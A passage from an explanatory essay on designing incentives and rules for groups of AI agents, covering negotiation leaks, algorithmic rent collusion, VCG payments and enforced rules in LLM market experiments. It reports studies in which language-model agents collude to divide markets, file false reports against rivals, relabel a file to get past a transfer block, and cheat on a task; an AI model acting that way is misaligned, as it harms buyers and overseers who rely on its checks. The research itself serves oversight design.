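On situations written later, the better group leaked more often, in 18% of runs. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty kept Claude Sonnet's failure rate to 19.4%. But none of the methods that Li and Shi tried got rid of both problems, and a method that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone, and language models did part of the scoring.)

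A principal can avoid some of these leaks by not giving the agent the minimum price, since the agent can't reveal a number it doesn't have. For example, the principal could let the agent accept offers of $13,000 or more and require it to ask about lower ones, though asking slows the negotiation.

One objection to separate goals is that hard bargaining can prevent a good deal. If the seller's agent insists on $13,500 and the buyer's agent on $12,500, the sale falls through and the two principals lose $2,000 between them. Agents that pooled their limits would always find the deal. The principals could agree in advance to give both limits to a neutral program that picks the midpoint, here $13,000, so that each would have consented to the split. But the seller could raise the price to $13,750 by claiming that her minimum was $13,500, so the program would also need rules that reward honesty.

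Separate goals also favour the principal with the better negotiator. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models from different companies bargain over supply contracts. Gemini did better than GPT and Qwen3-Max, consistently taking more of the gains than a theoretical benchmark predicted. The choice of model on each side can shift money from one firm to the other. The paper treats the prompt as the principal's contract with the agent, since it determines what the agent may say and how patient it is. A principal with a weak model or a careless prompt may do worse than under a fair split, even if its agent is loyal.

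### Sharing with strangers

In an open system, anyone can add an agent and nobody can inspect every agent's goals, so an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. In *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (2018), Belzner, Schmid and colleagues studied what happens when agents can give part of their rewards to others.

In an introductory example, a yellow agent and a blue agent compete for coins. An agent earns 2 for a coin of its own colour and 1 for the other colour. If both go for the same coin, each has an even chance of getting it. The table shows the agents' expected earnings when a blue coin appears.

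| What happens | Yellow | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go for the coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow stays away and blue pays it nothing | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Yellow stays away and blue pays it 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Yellow stays away and blue pays it 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The group gains 0.5 when yellow stays away. Both agents benefit if blue pays yellow more than 0.5 and less than 1 to do so. Belzner and colleagues use a payment of 1 as their example, which leaves blue no better off than competing for the coin.

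In larger groups, each agent decides how much to give, and the system divides its gift equally among all the others:

payoff = own reward − amount given + average amount given by the others

Belzner and colleagues tested this rule in two simulated markets with 10, 50 or 100 agents. Each agent chose how much to produce and how much to give away, and too much production lowered the rewards for everyone. The group's total reward rose with the number of agents that shared, especially in bigger groups. But defectors, which gave nothing, earned more than the sharers around them.

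The paper shows these results only in graphs, but the formula illustrates the defector's advantage. Suppose ten agents each earn 3, give away 1 and receive 1 from the others, so each ends with 3. If one stops giving, it ends with 4 and the other nine drop to about 2.89 each. The defector's gain equals the others' combined loss, so the group as a whole loses only if the agents also go back to overproducing.

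In Belzner and colleagues' formula, each unit an agent gives lowers its own payoff by one unit, whatever the others do, so a self-interested agent that decides only once should give nothing. Belzner and colleagues instead call the choice a dilemma with no rational answer, because an agent that shares risks being exploited and one that doesn't may earn less than if it had shared. Some of the sharing in their simulations may have come from the search method, which kept trying random amounts and could not try amounts below zero.

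Sharing makes more sense when the agents meet again. Suppose blue coins keep appearing, and yellow stays away only as long as blue has always paid it 0.75. Blue earns 1.25 per coin by paying. If it refuses once, it earns 2 for that coin and then 1 for each later one, because yellow goes back to competing. If δ is again the value an agent places on the next round, paying is the better choice when:

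1.25 ≥ 2(1 − δ) + 1δ, which means δ ≥ 0.75

Yellow is a conditional cooperator and can lose at most one payment to blue. This limit on its losses is the best reply to the claim that agents in open systems have to be selfish. Belzner and colleagues' agents could not cooperate conditionally because they had no memory and played no repeated rounds. Belzner and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could change the outcome.

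Conditional cooperation requires agents to recognise one another. If blue can return under a new name after each refusal, it can collect 2 every time from a partner that trusts newcomers. An agent that distrusts newcomers avoids this but loses some good partners. The payments can also reveal private information, as Belzner and colleagues warn, since the amount an agent gives is a clue to what it values.

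Agents with separate goals can still work in teams. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, found that self-interested agents form teams on their own and are better off for it. Free-riding can make these teams unstable, so some are short-lived, but temporary teams may be good enough in an open system.

### When the shared goal is a cartel

In the coin game, cooperation harms nobody outside the group. Cooperation among sellers can harm their customers. Suppose two landlords own similar buildings, and each loses some tenants to the other when it raises its rent:

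flats let = 120 − 0.08 × own rent + 0.04 × the other's rent

The table shows the monthly results, ignoring costs.

| Rents charged | Landlord 1's income | Landlord 2's income | Flats let |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both $1,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | 160 |
| Both $1,500 | $90,000 | $90,000 | 120 |
| Landlord 1 $1,125, landlord 2 $1,500 | $101,250 | $67,500 | 135 |

If each landlord's pricing agent maximises its own income, the only equilibrium rent is $1,000. At $1,500, either agent could earn more by undercutting the other. If both agents maximise the landlords' combined income, they choose $1,500. Tenants then pay 50% more, and 40 more flats stand empty. The tenants have no agent in this system, so only competition between the landlords protects them.

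American authorities accused RealPage, a Texas company, of helping landlords to coordinate in this way. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products drew on confidential data from competing landlords:

- rental applications
- signed leases
- renewal offers and whether tenants accepted them
- estimates and forecasts of occupancy.

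Much of this came straight from the software that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases.

The government's complaint, first filed in August 2024, made three main allegations. The first was that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage. The second was that they had agreed to use software that aligned their prices, including "guardrails" that overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to raise rents. The third was that RealPage had used its mass of data to monopolise the market for such software. The Department of Justice also described meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying damages to the government.

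The landlords remained separate businesses with separate profits. But if the allegations are right, taking advice from one program that had everyone's data moved them closer to a collective goal.

### How much rents rose

President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers (2024) estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* that landlords' coordination through pricing software cost tenants in buildings using it an average of $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The council estimated how easily tenants could go elsewhere, then compared the markup that landlords using the same software would choose together with the markup they would choose separately.

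This method assumes that the landlords were coordinating and then calculates the cost. The council took its evidence for coordination from earlier work by the economists Calder-Wang and Kim, who have since published a lower figure. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates an average markup of $25 a month on about 4.2 million homes. Their slides from the same month (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) give $53. The estimate evidently depends heavily on the details of the model.

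Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence that coordination happened at all is more careful. Pricing software can raise rents without coordination, by reacting faster when demand grows. To separate this effect from coordination, they studied buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used the software cut their rents and filled more flats than similar buildings without it. A landlord who reacts quickly but sets rents independently would do the same, and it benefited tenants.

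However, landlords using the software charged higher rents and had more empty flats where more of the neighbouring buildings used it too. If the software only helped landlords react faster, rents and occupancy would move in the same direction. Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated what tenants in ten cities were willing to pay for different flats, and used this to compare two explanations of the observed rents. The rents fitted better with landlords maximising the joint profit of everyone using the same program than with landlords maximising their own. The study found no such sign of coordination between users of different programs.

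Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they did not detect an act of collusion and had no access to the algorithms. Pooled data could also change rents without any coordination, because each landlord would know more about demand when setting its own price. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate the effect of better information from that of coordination. An analysis published by PYMNTS gives a reason to expect coordination to have a small effect. When buildings are nearly full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords gain less by coordinating.

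### Where the law stands in late 2026

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. It may train its software's models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The software must also let landlords reject a recommendation freely, and any limit on rent cuts must match the limit on rent increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

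In March 2026, the *Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina placed similar restrictions on Greystar, one of the landlords in the case. Greystar may not use pricing software that pools confidential data from different owners' properties, unless the software complies with RealPage's settlement. That judgment also involved no trial and no admission.

Tenants brought a separate class action in Tennessee. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court there has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing. Several states are still pursuing their own claims and have told the North Carolina court that the federal settlement does not end them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

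New York tried to go further with a law against setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision, holding that the software's recommendations are commercial speech and that RealPage would probably win its challenge. The judge called the case a "close call", according to Devlin (2026), *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*. The state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*.

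No court has ruled after a trial on whether RealPage's software was an illegal cartel. The settlements mostly restrict the data that competitors can pool. A designer who builds pricing agents for competing sellers in the United States would be wise to keep each seller's confidential data separate, even if no agent has instructions to raise the group's profit.

### Self-interested agents can also learn to collude

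Separate goals and separate data may not be enough to keep prices down. In the example with two landlords, suppose both charge $1,500 and each agent will drop to $1,000 for good if the other undercuts it. An agent that undercuts gains $11,250 in the first month and loses $10,000 in every later month. An agent therefore does better to keep the rent high if its δ from one month to the next is above about 0.53. The threat works like yellow's threat in the coin game, so the same conditional cooperation that protects honest sharers from exploitation also protects a cartel from price cuts.

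Learning programs can discover how to collude without being instructed to. Calder-Wang and Kim cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), among others, in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error ended up colluding. They also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that after stations adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose where two stations competed but not where a station had no rival. A station with no rival has nobody to collude with, so this suggests that the algorithms had weakened competition. Other researchers doubt that learned collusion is common, because real markets are messier than simulations.

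Giving agents individual goals therefore makes collusion avoidable but doesn't rule it out. Agents with a collective goal choose the cartel price as soon as they can work it out. To sustain that price, self-interested agents must also find a strategy that punishes price cuts, detect when a rival cuts its price, and give enough weight to future profits. A designer or regulator can disrupt any of these conditions with rules that make secret coordination harder or less profitable.

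### Checkers without a stake in the result

A designer may want agents to disagree. Suppose one agent writes code and another checks it, and the pair earns 10 for each piece of code that the client accepts. If they split the money equally, the checker loses 5 whenever it reports a fault that the client would have missed. If the checker instead earns 2 for each real fault it reports and loses 2 for each false alarm, it should report any suspected fault that it thinks is more likely real than not.

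A checker that shares the team's reward can still be useful against mistakes that lower the measured score, but it has a reason to ignore cheating that raises it. In the betting task that Zarov and colleagues used, the faulty prediction model would have lowered everybody's reward, so exposing it was in everybody's interest. In their compiler task, a teammate that reported the cheating agent would have lost the team most of its reward.

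In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could safely get help from AI systems more capable than themselves by keeping the systems independent, with some proposing solutions and others looking for flaws in them. Many worry that such systems would collude against their users, but Drexler argues that collusion is not inevitable and that designers can make it fragile. They can use many systems with different knowledge and tasks, limit communication between them, and reward those that expose a flaw. Collusion would then require every participant to stay silent, because any one honest system could expose it.

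In the code-checking example, adding checkers can make bribery unprofitable. An agent that has written faulty code and stands to earn 10 could pay a single checker 3 to keep quiet, which is more than the 2 the checker would earn by reporting the fault. With six checkers, each able to earn 2 by reporting, the agent would have to pay more than 12 to keep them all quiet, which is more than it stands to earn.

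Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, doubts that this would work with very capable systems. He argues that if they could reason about one another's code, they could probably coordinate well enough to act as a single agent, and might not even need to exchange messages. Sinishaw and colleagues found that copies of one model already tend to match their choices well without communicating, although the games they tested were simple and did not involve deception. The agents in Huang and colleagues' monitoring simulation never got past the monitor, but that is weak evidence about much stronger systems.

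This disagreement depends on whether systems with different goals could trust one another to honor a secret bargain. Drexler's conditions make such trust harder, and they seem worth having even if they eventually fail. But giving six copies of one model separate rewards meets only some of those conditions. The copies are also likely to overlook the same faults, so extra checkers add little, just as extra votes add little when agents copy one another. Independent checking therefore needs different models or different evidence as well as separate rewards.

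### Coordinating through prices

A collective goal also requires somebody to work out what is best for everyone. Belzner and colleagues note that optimising for all agents jointly is impossible if agents cannot reveal their preferences, and that it scales poorly. Ten agents with ten options each have ten billion possible combinations. Even the six fire chiefs sometimes had too little time to consider everyone.

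Prices can reduce the calculation. Suppose a server has six hours of computing time to sell to three agents. Each agent knows only what each additional hour is worth to itself:

| Agent | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | $12 | $10 | $8 | $5 |
| Images | $9 | $7 | $4 | $1 |
| Text | $6 | $3 | $2 | $1 |

The server announces a price per hour, and each agent requests a number of hours. If the requests total more than six hours, the server raises the price, and if they total less, it lowers the price. At $4.50, the agents request seven hours. At $5.50, they request six: three for video, two for images and one for text.

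This division is worth $52 in total, compared with $47 if each agent got two hours, and the server didn't need the values in the table to reach it. No other division is worth more, because every hour sold is worth more than $5.50 to its buyer and every hour an agent declined is worth less than that to the agent.

The weakness is that an agent can affect the price. If the video agent never asks for more than two hours, the price has to fall to about $3.50 before the others take the remaining four. The video agent's profit (the value of its hours minus what it pays) rises from $13.50 to $15, but the total value of the six hours falls from $52 to $48. With many small buyers, each has less influence on the price and less reason to hold back. A single owner of all three agents can avoid this by programming them to answer honestly, and so can use prices to reduce calculation without making the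 agents self-interested.

Bohte and La Poutré describe a market of this kind for road freight in *Emergent Intelligence in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*. A software agent in each truck bids for loads in repeated auctions and works out which combination of loads would be most profitable, so no dispatcher has to plan every route. As the agents got better at anticipating future loads to raise their own profits, the cost of transport fell. The article gives no figures for the saving.

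Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested a market in which agents traded real goods for real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. NDTV reports that 69 people took part, each with $100 to spend, and that Anthropic turned every interview into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted offers and haggled. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

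A central planner would have needed far more information than the agents, which had to know only their own owners' wishes and the offers they received. If each deal was for a different item, the planner would have required up to 68 valuations per item, or more than 12,600 in all, to find the colleague who valued each one most. Participants were enthusiastic, and some said they would pay for such a service, but this does not show that the goods went to the people who valued them most. A skilled agent may also have got its owner a better price at a colleague's expense.

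Prices also measure value by what an owner is willing to pay. In the server example, a hospital's text agent with a small budget could lose its hour to an advertiser's video agent, even if the hospital's work mattered more. And prices leave out harm to anyone who is not buying or selling, unless somebody adds a charge for it.

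## Changing the rules so that self-interested agents cooperate

Charging self-interested agents for the harm they cause is one way to make them cooperate without changing their goals. Each agent still maximises its own payoff, but the designer changes the payoffs of its actions. The table lists the main settings, with examples from the pool game, where an agent gains 0.5 by keeping its unit.

| Setting | What it changes for the agent | Example |
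|---|---|---|
| Price or charge | The cost of an action | Keeping a unit costs 0.6, so giving pays 0.1 more |
| Quota | The actions it can take | Every agent has to give at least half a unit |
| Penalty | The expected cost of breaking a rule | A fine of 3 that catches one keeper in four costs 0.75 on average |
| Reputation | Its future earnings | A keeper gains 0.5 now but loses 1 if the others exclude it from the next round |
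| Binding agreement | What the others do if it refuses | The agents give only if all four sign, so signing pays 2 and refusing pays 1 |
| Contact rules | The deals it can arrange | Rival sellers cannot message each other to agree on a price |

Quotas and contact rules remove options, while the other settings leave every option open but change which one benefits an agent most. Rewording the agents' goals in the prompt does neither, which may be why it reduced the waste on the shared server without ending it.

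### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Ten agents each send a van from a depot to the same town. The main road always takes 10 minutes. The short cut takes 1 minute for every van on it, so it takes 3 minutes with three vans and 10 with ten. If all ten vans take the short cut, no agent can shorten its trip by switching to the main road.

Each van on the short cut delays every other van there by 1 minute. Suppose its agent has to pay for that delay, with a charge in minutes equal to the number of other vans on the short cut. With five vans there, each spends 5 minutes and pays 4, for a total of 9, which is less than the 10 minutes on the main road. A sixth van would spend 6 minutes and pay 5, for a total of 11, so it stays on the main road.

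| | Vans on main road | Vans on short cut | Time on short cut | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 10 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Charge for delay | 5 | 5 | 5 minutes | 75 minutes |

No other split has a lower total. The charge works because a van's own time plus its charge equals what its trip adds to everyone's total time. In effect, the charge gives a selfish agent a difference reward, with staying at the depot as the baseline. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such charges in 1920.

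The agents gain little at first. Vans on the main road still take 10 minutes, and those on the short cut have a cost of 9. The charges total 20, so most of the 25 minutes saved goes to whoever collects them. If the collector pays each agent a fixed rebate of 2, the costs drop to 8 and 7, and everyone is better off than before. The rebate must not depend on the agent's route, or it would weaken the charge.

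A fixed toll of 4.5 minutes would produce the same split. But if roadworks slowed the main road to 16 minutes, all ten vans would pay the toll and take the short cut, when eight would be best. A charge based on the actual delay would adjust. A quota of five vans also brings the total down to 75, but it gives the places to whoever arrives first, while a charge gives them to the agents with the most urgent deliveries.

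### Payments that make honesty pay

Anyone can count the vans on a road. It is harder to measure harm on the server that sold six hours of computing time, because only the agents know what each hour is worth to them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment solves this problem. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. It works in three steps:

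1. Each agent reports what every hour is worth to it.
2. The server divides the hours so that their total reported value is as high as possible.
3. Each agent pays for what the others lose because it is there.

In symbols:

payment = the others' best total without this agent − the others' total with it

| Agent | Hours | Value to the agent | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Profit |
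|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3 | $30 | $31 | $22 | $9 | $21 |
| Images | 2 | $16 | $44 | $36 | $8 | $8 |
| Text | 1 | $6 | $51 | $46 | $5 | $1 |

An agent's profit is the total value with it ($52) minus the total value without it. For the video agent, that is $52 − $31 = $21. This profit equals the agent's difference reward when the baseline is the agent's absence.

As with any difference reward, an agent's profit rises and falls with the group's total, which the server maximises using the agents' reports. An agent therefore does best by reporting its true values, whatever the others report. The video agent gained under a single price by pretending to want only two hours, but doing so now would lower its profit from $21 to $17.

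The guarantee covers only an agent acting alone under one name. Suppose two hours are available. One agent needs both for a job worth $10, and two others each need one hour for a job worth $4. With honest reports, the big job gets both hours. If both small agents claim that their jobs are worth $10, they win. Each pays nothing, because the others' reported total is $10 whether or not it takes part. The hours then produce $8 of value instead of $10. A single agent that wants both hours can do the same by registering under two names, so the method needs reliable identities.

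The payments may also fail to balance. In the car sale, the VCG rule charges the buyer $12,000, the seller's minimum, and pays the seller $14,000, the buyer's maximum. Both have reason to be honest, but somebody else has to supply the $2,000 difference. On the server, the payments leave a surplus of $22, and returning it in a way that depends on the reports could give agents a reason to lie again.

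The amount of calculation can be another obstacle. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions auctions that assign robots collision-free paths. To charge VCG payments for 20 robots, the auctioneer would have to find the best set of paths 21 times, once with all the robots and then once leaving out each robot in turn.

Simpler markets can still help. In Economy of Minds, agents compete to contribute to each stage of a task. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that the system generally performed worse when the researchers removed elements such as the auction. A designer can also have a program search for the right incentives. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent led other learning agents to cooperate, and in certain games they kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planning agent off.

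### Enforced rules for language-model sellers

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules could stop language models from dividing up a market. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each made two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival could. The set-up follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a unit cost 40 or 50 to make and the price was 100 minus half the total quantity. Those numbers give the following results per round:

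| What each firm does | Cheap product | Other product | Price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competes (the equilibrium) | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Leaves one product to its rival and sells like a monopolist | 60 | 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 |
| Typical pattern in Lin and colleagues' experiment | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the public sales data for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a product, and applied published penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round (at least $200), and finally a suspension. It could reduce its fines by returning to normal competition. Every round, the firms received a notice of their status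 and how to recover.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market became, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced rules |
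|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the average grade for all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

The rules rest on a simple condition for a penalty to deter:

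chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In the market above, a firm gains 356 per round when both firms move from competition to monopoly. A fine of 35% of its profit would be 630, so the firm would have to face it at least 57% of the time to cancel that gain. If the fine were 100% of profit, 20% of the time would be enough. The firms did not simply learn to comply, since the program issued 427 fines in 90 runs and gave at least one warning or penalty in 81 of them.

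The experiment is good evidence that enforcement changed how the firms divided the market, but weaker evidence that it helped buyers. A firm that makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other counts as a severe colluder on this scale, yet the price at those quantities is 57.5, lower than under competition. The program also penalised the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to grade collusion, so a firm could improve its grade without competing any harder. Only the firms under enforced rules received regular notices, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

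A companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), also titled *Institutional AI*, explains why they prefer changing payoffs to changing goals. A capable model may develop unintended goals and treat written instructions as optional when they interfere with those goals. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want compliance to be the best choice even for an agent that doesn't care about the rule.

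Written rules are sometimes more effective. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had language models decide who should work on a confidential file. Sending it to an outside specialist earned 10 points, or 9 if the model first got the required approval. Models that had not been told of this requirement violated it in 46 of 384 runs. A short written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to zero.

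The two results are compatible. A model lost only 1 point by getting approval, and the detailed rule explained that ordinary changes to the file would not lift the restriction. By contrast, a seller told not to divide the market has to judge how much specialisation is too much, while its main instruction is to make a profit. Detailed instructions take little effort, so they are worth trying first when the forbidden action is easy to describe and the agent loses little by obeying.

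### Sanctions and contracts among language models

In Zarov and colleagues' games, contributions to a common pool stayed high when players could punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose whether to play in a group that allowed punishment. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member 1 extra or take 3 away. The other group allowed neither.

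| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |

The models trained to reason at length, o1-mini and o3-mini, gave less than the others. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer. One copy described free-riding as the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain". Sanctions could do little to change this because o1-mini usually joined the group without them. If agents can opt out of penalties, the penalties may not reach the agents that most need restraining.

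Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models almost always defected in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. They also told every model to maximise its own points, whereas the 2025 experiment gave no goal and so measured the models' habits.

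Tewolde and colleagues then compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile for each agent. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four dilemmas, one of which was a three-player public goods game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

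| Rules | Gain achieved | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 32% | – |
| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | – |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

The public goods game shows how the best two, contracts and mediators, work. Each player gets 1.5 if all three give and 1 if none do, but any player gains 0.5 by keeping, whatever the others do. Under a contract, a player that keeps might owe the others 0.6 in total, so keeping would leave it worse off. A mediator could announce that it will give on everyone's behalf if all three delegate to it, and otherwise keep on behalf of those who did. If the other two delegate, a player then gets 1.5 by delegating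 and at most 1 by staying out.

The models had to propose and vote on the contracts and mediators themselves. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. Selection also favoured cooperation under these rules, whereas in the one-off game it drove out the more cooperative models.

Contracts have weaknesses. If every player expects the others to reject a contract, no player gains by accepting it alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. One side can also get most of the gains. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of the gain it would have made if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 56%.

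Reputation worked surprisingly badly, given how well rating protocols work in theory. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A rating that specifies exactly what an agent should do may work better than a raw history.

Results from simple games may also overstate what rules can achieve. EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety* reports that mediation, contracts and structured communication recovered only 14–18% of the lost welfare in GT-HarmBench, a test with 15 models and 2,009 scenarios.

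### The case for designing institutions

In the position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that safety researchers should evaluate groups of agents together with the rules that govern them. Testing each model by itself misses part of the risk, because agents that are well behaved on their own can still exhaust the code, databases or computing power they share.

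The paper focuses on sanctions because they give rules consequences, but it does not call for more punishment. Sanctions should be proportionate, reversible, understandable to agents and imposed by a legitimate source. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues also want people to have a say in which values the rules reflect, even if AI systems eventually design and run them.

Supporters of this approach can accept that well-intentioned models are still needed. The Cosmos Institute's *of swarms and sand gods* does so, although it favours limiting what agents can do over trusting their good character. How much such models are needed depends on how well the rules withstand agents that try to get around them.

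### How agents get around rules

A rule gives agents something new to exploit. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents, chatbot services and fishing companies that could report one another for breaking rules. The researchers had trained half of the agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. At first, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The agents with this training filed false reports against their competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones.

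In the fishing simulation, the same models mostly told the truth. Removing any rival helps a marketing agent, but a fishing company gains most by removing the rivals that overfish. False reports are therefore a greater danger where competitors are interchangeable.

Having a small language model check each report helped, but a liar could keep trying at no cost. Ye and Steinhardt's best all-round method gives each agent a reliability score and lowers it by more for every further false report:

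reliability = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

Each agent starts with a score of 0.67. If k is 3, false reports count more than valid ones, and an agent's score after ten of each would be 0.07. If they counted equally, it would be 0.52. A report from an agent with a low score no longer triggers a check by itself. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. A harsher rule removed any agent whose report failed the check. It did best in several settings but worse than chance in one, because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

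Agents can also get around a rule by changing what it checks. In one version of Abdullah X's file experiment, a program blocked transfers based on the file's current label. Some models changed the label and then sent the file in 22 of the 96 runs designed to allow this. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22. A program that checked the file's original permission stopped every violation.

### Who enforces the rules, and at what cost

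Ye and Steinhardt's method depends on a checker that is itself a language model, and a clever agent could try to mislead it. An enforcer may also have poor incentives. In the public goods game with sanctions, punishing a free-rider cost the punisher a token, while everyone shared the benefit of better behaviour, so each player would rather leave the punishing to someone else. A separate enforcer avoids this problem, but it needs a reason to be accurate and someone to check its decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made the decisions easier to check by publishing the penalties in advance and recording every decision in a log that nobody could alter. People can use the log to check whether the program followed its rules, but they have to judge separately whether the rules were sensible.

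Penalties can also stop agents from doing useful things. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models write contracts for a shared fishery, and a program enforced them. The agents often set catch limits far below what the fish stock could sustain. When regrowth was predictable, selfish groups reached 65% efficiency under enforced contracts and 84% with no contract. The fish lasted longer under contracts, but the agents seldom relaxed limits that had proved too strict, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient.

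However, an agent can still complete its task after an action is blocked. After the more reliable program in Abdullah X's experiment stopped a forbidden transfer, the model still finished the job properly in 44 of 51 runs. It could do so because the program left the model in control and there were other ways to finish the job.

### What rules cannot see

Huang, Tharas and colleagues raise the more basic objection that no contract can cover everything that matters. Suppose two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require both to contribute, but if nobody can observe how hard they work, each may put in as little effort as possible.

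The experiments used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in games where effort was hidden. In a version of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents under enforced contracts achieved 39% of the possible efficiency. Agents told to maximise the group's result achieved almost 100%, with or without a contract. In games without hidden effort, the gap between the two kinds of agent under enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

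They also prove that some loss is unavoidable, but the proof assumes that in some situations no available rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium. That assumption is plausible for open-ended work such as writing software, but much less so for the ten vans, whose effect on one another anyone can measure.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can ruin a group of agents that care about one another.

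### Rules or a collective goal

Rules are the better choice when the agents have different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prompts and training that make a model more considerate help only if its provider and user choose them. A platform can charge agents for using its server without knowing their goals.

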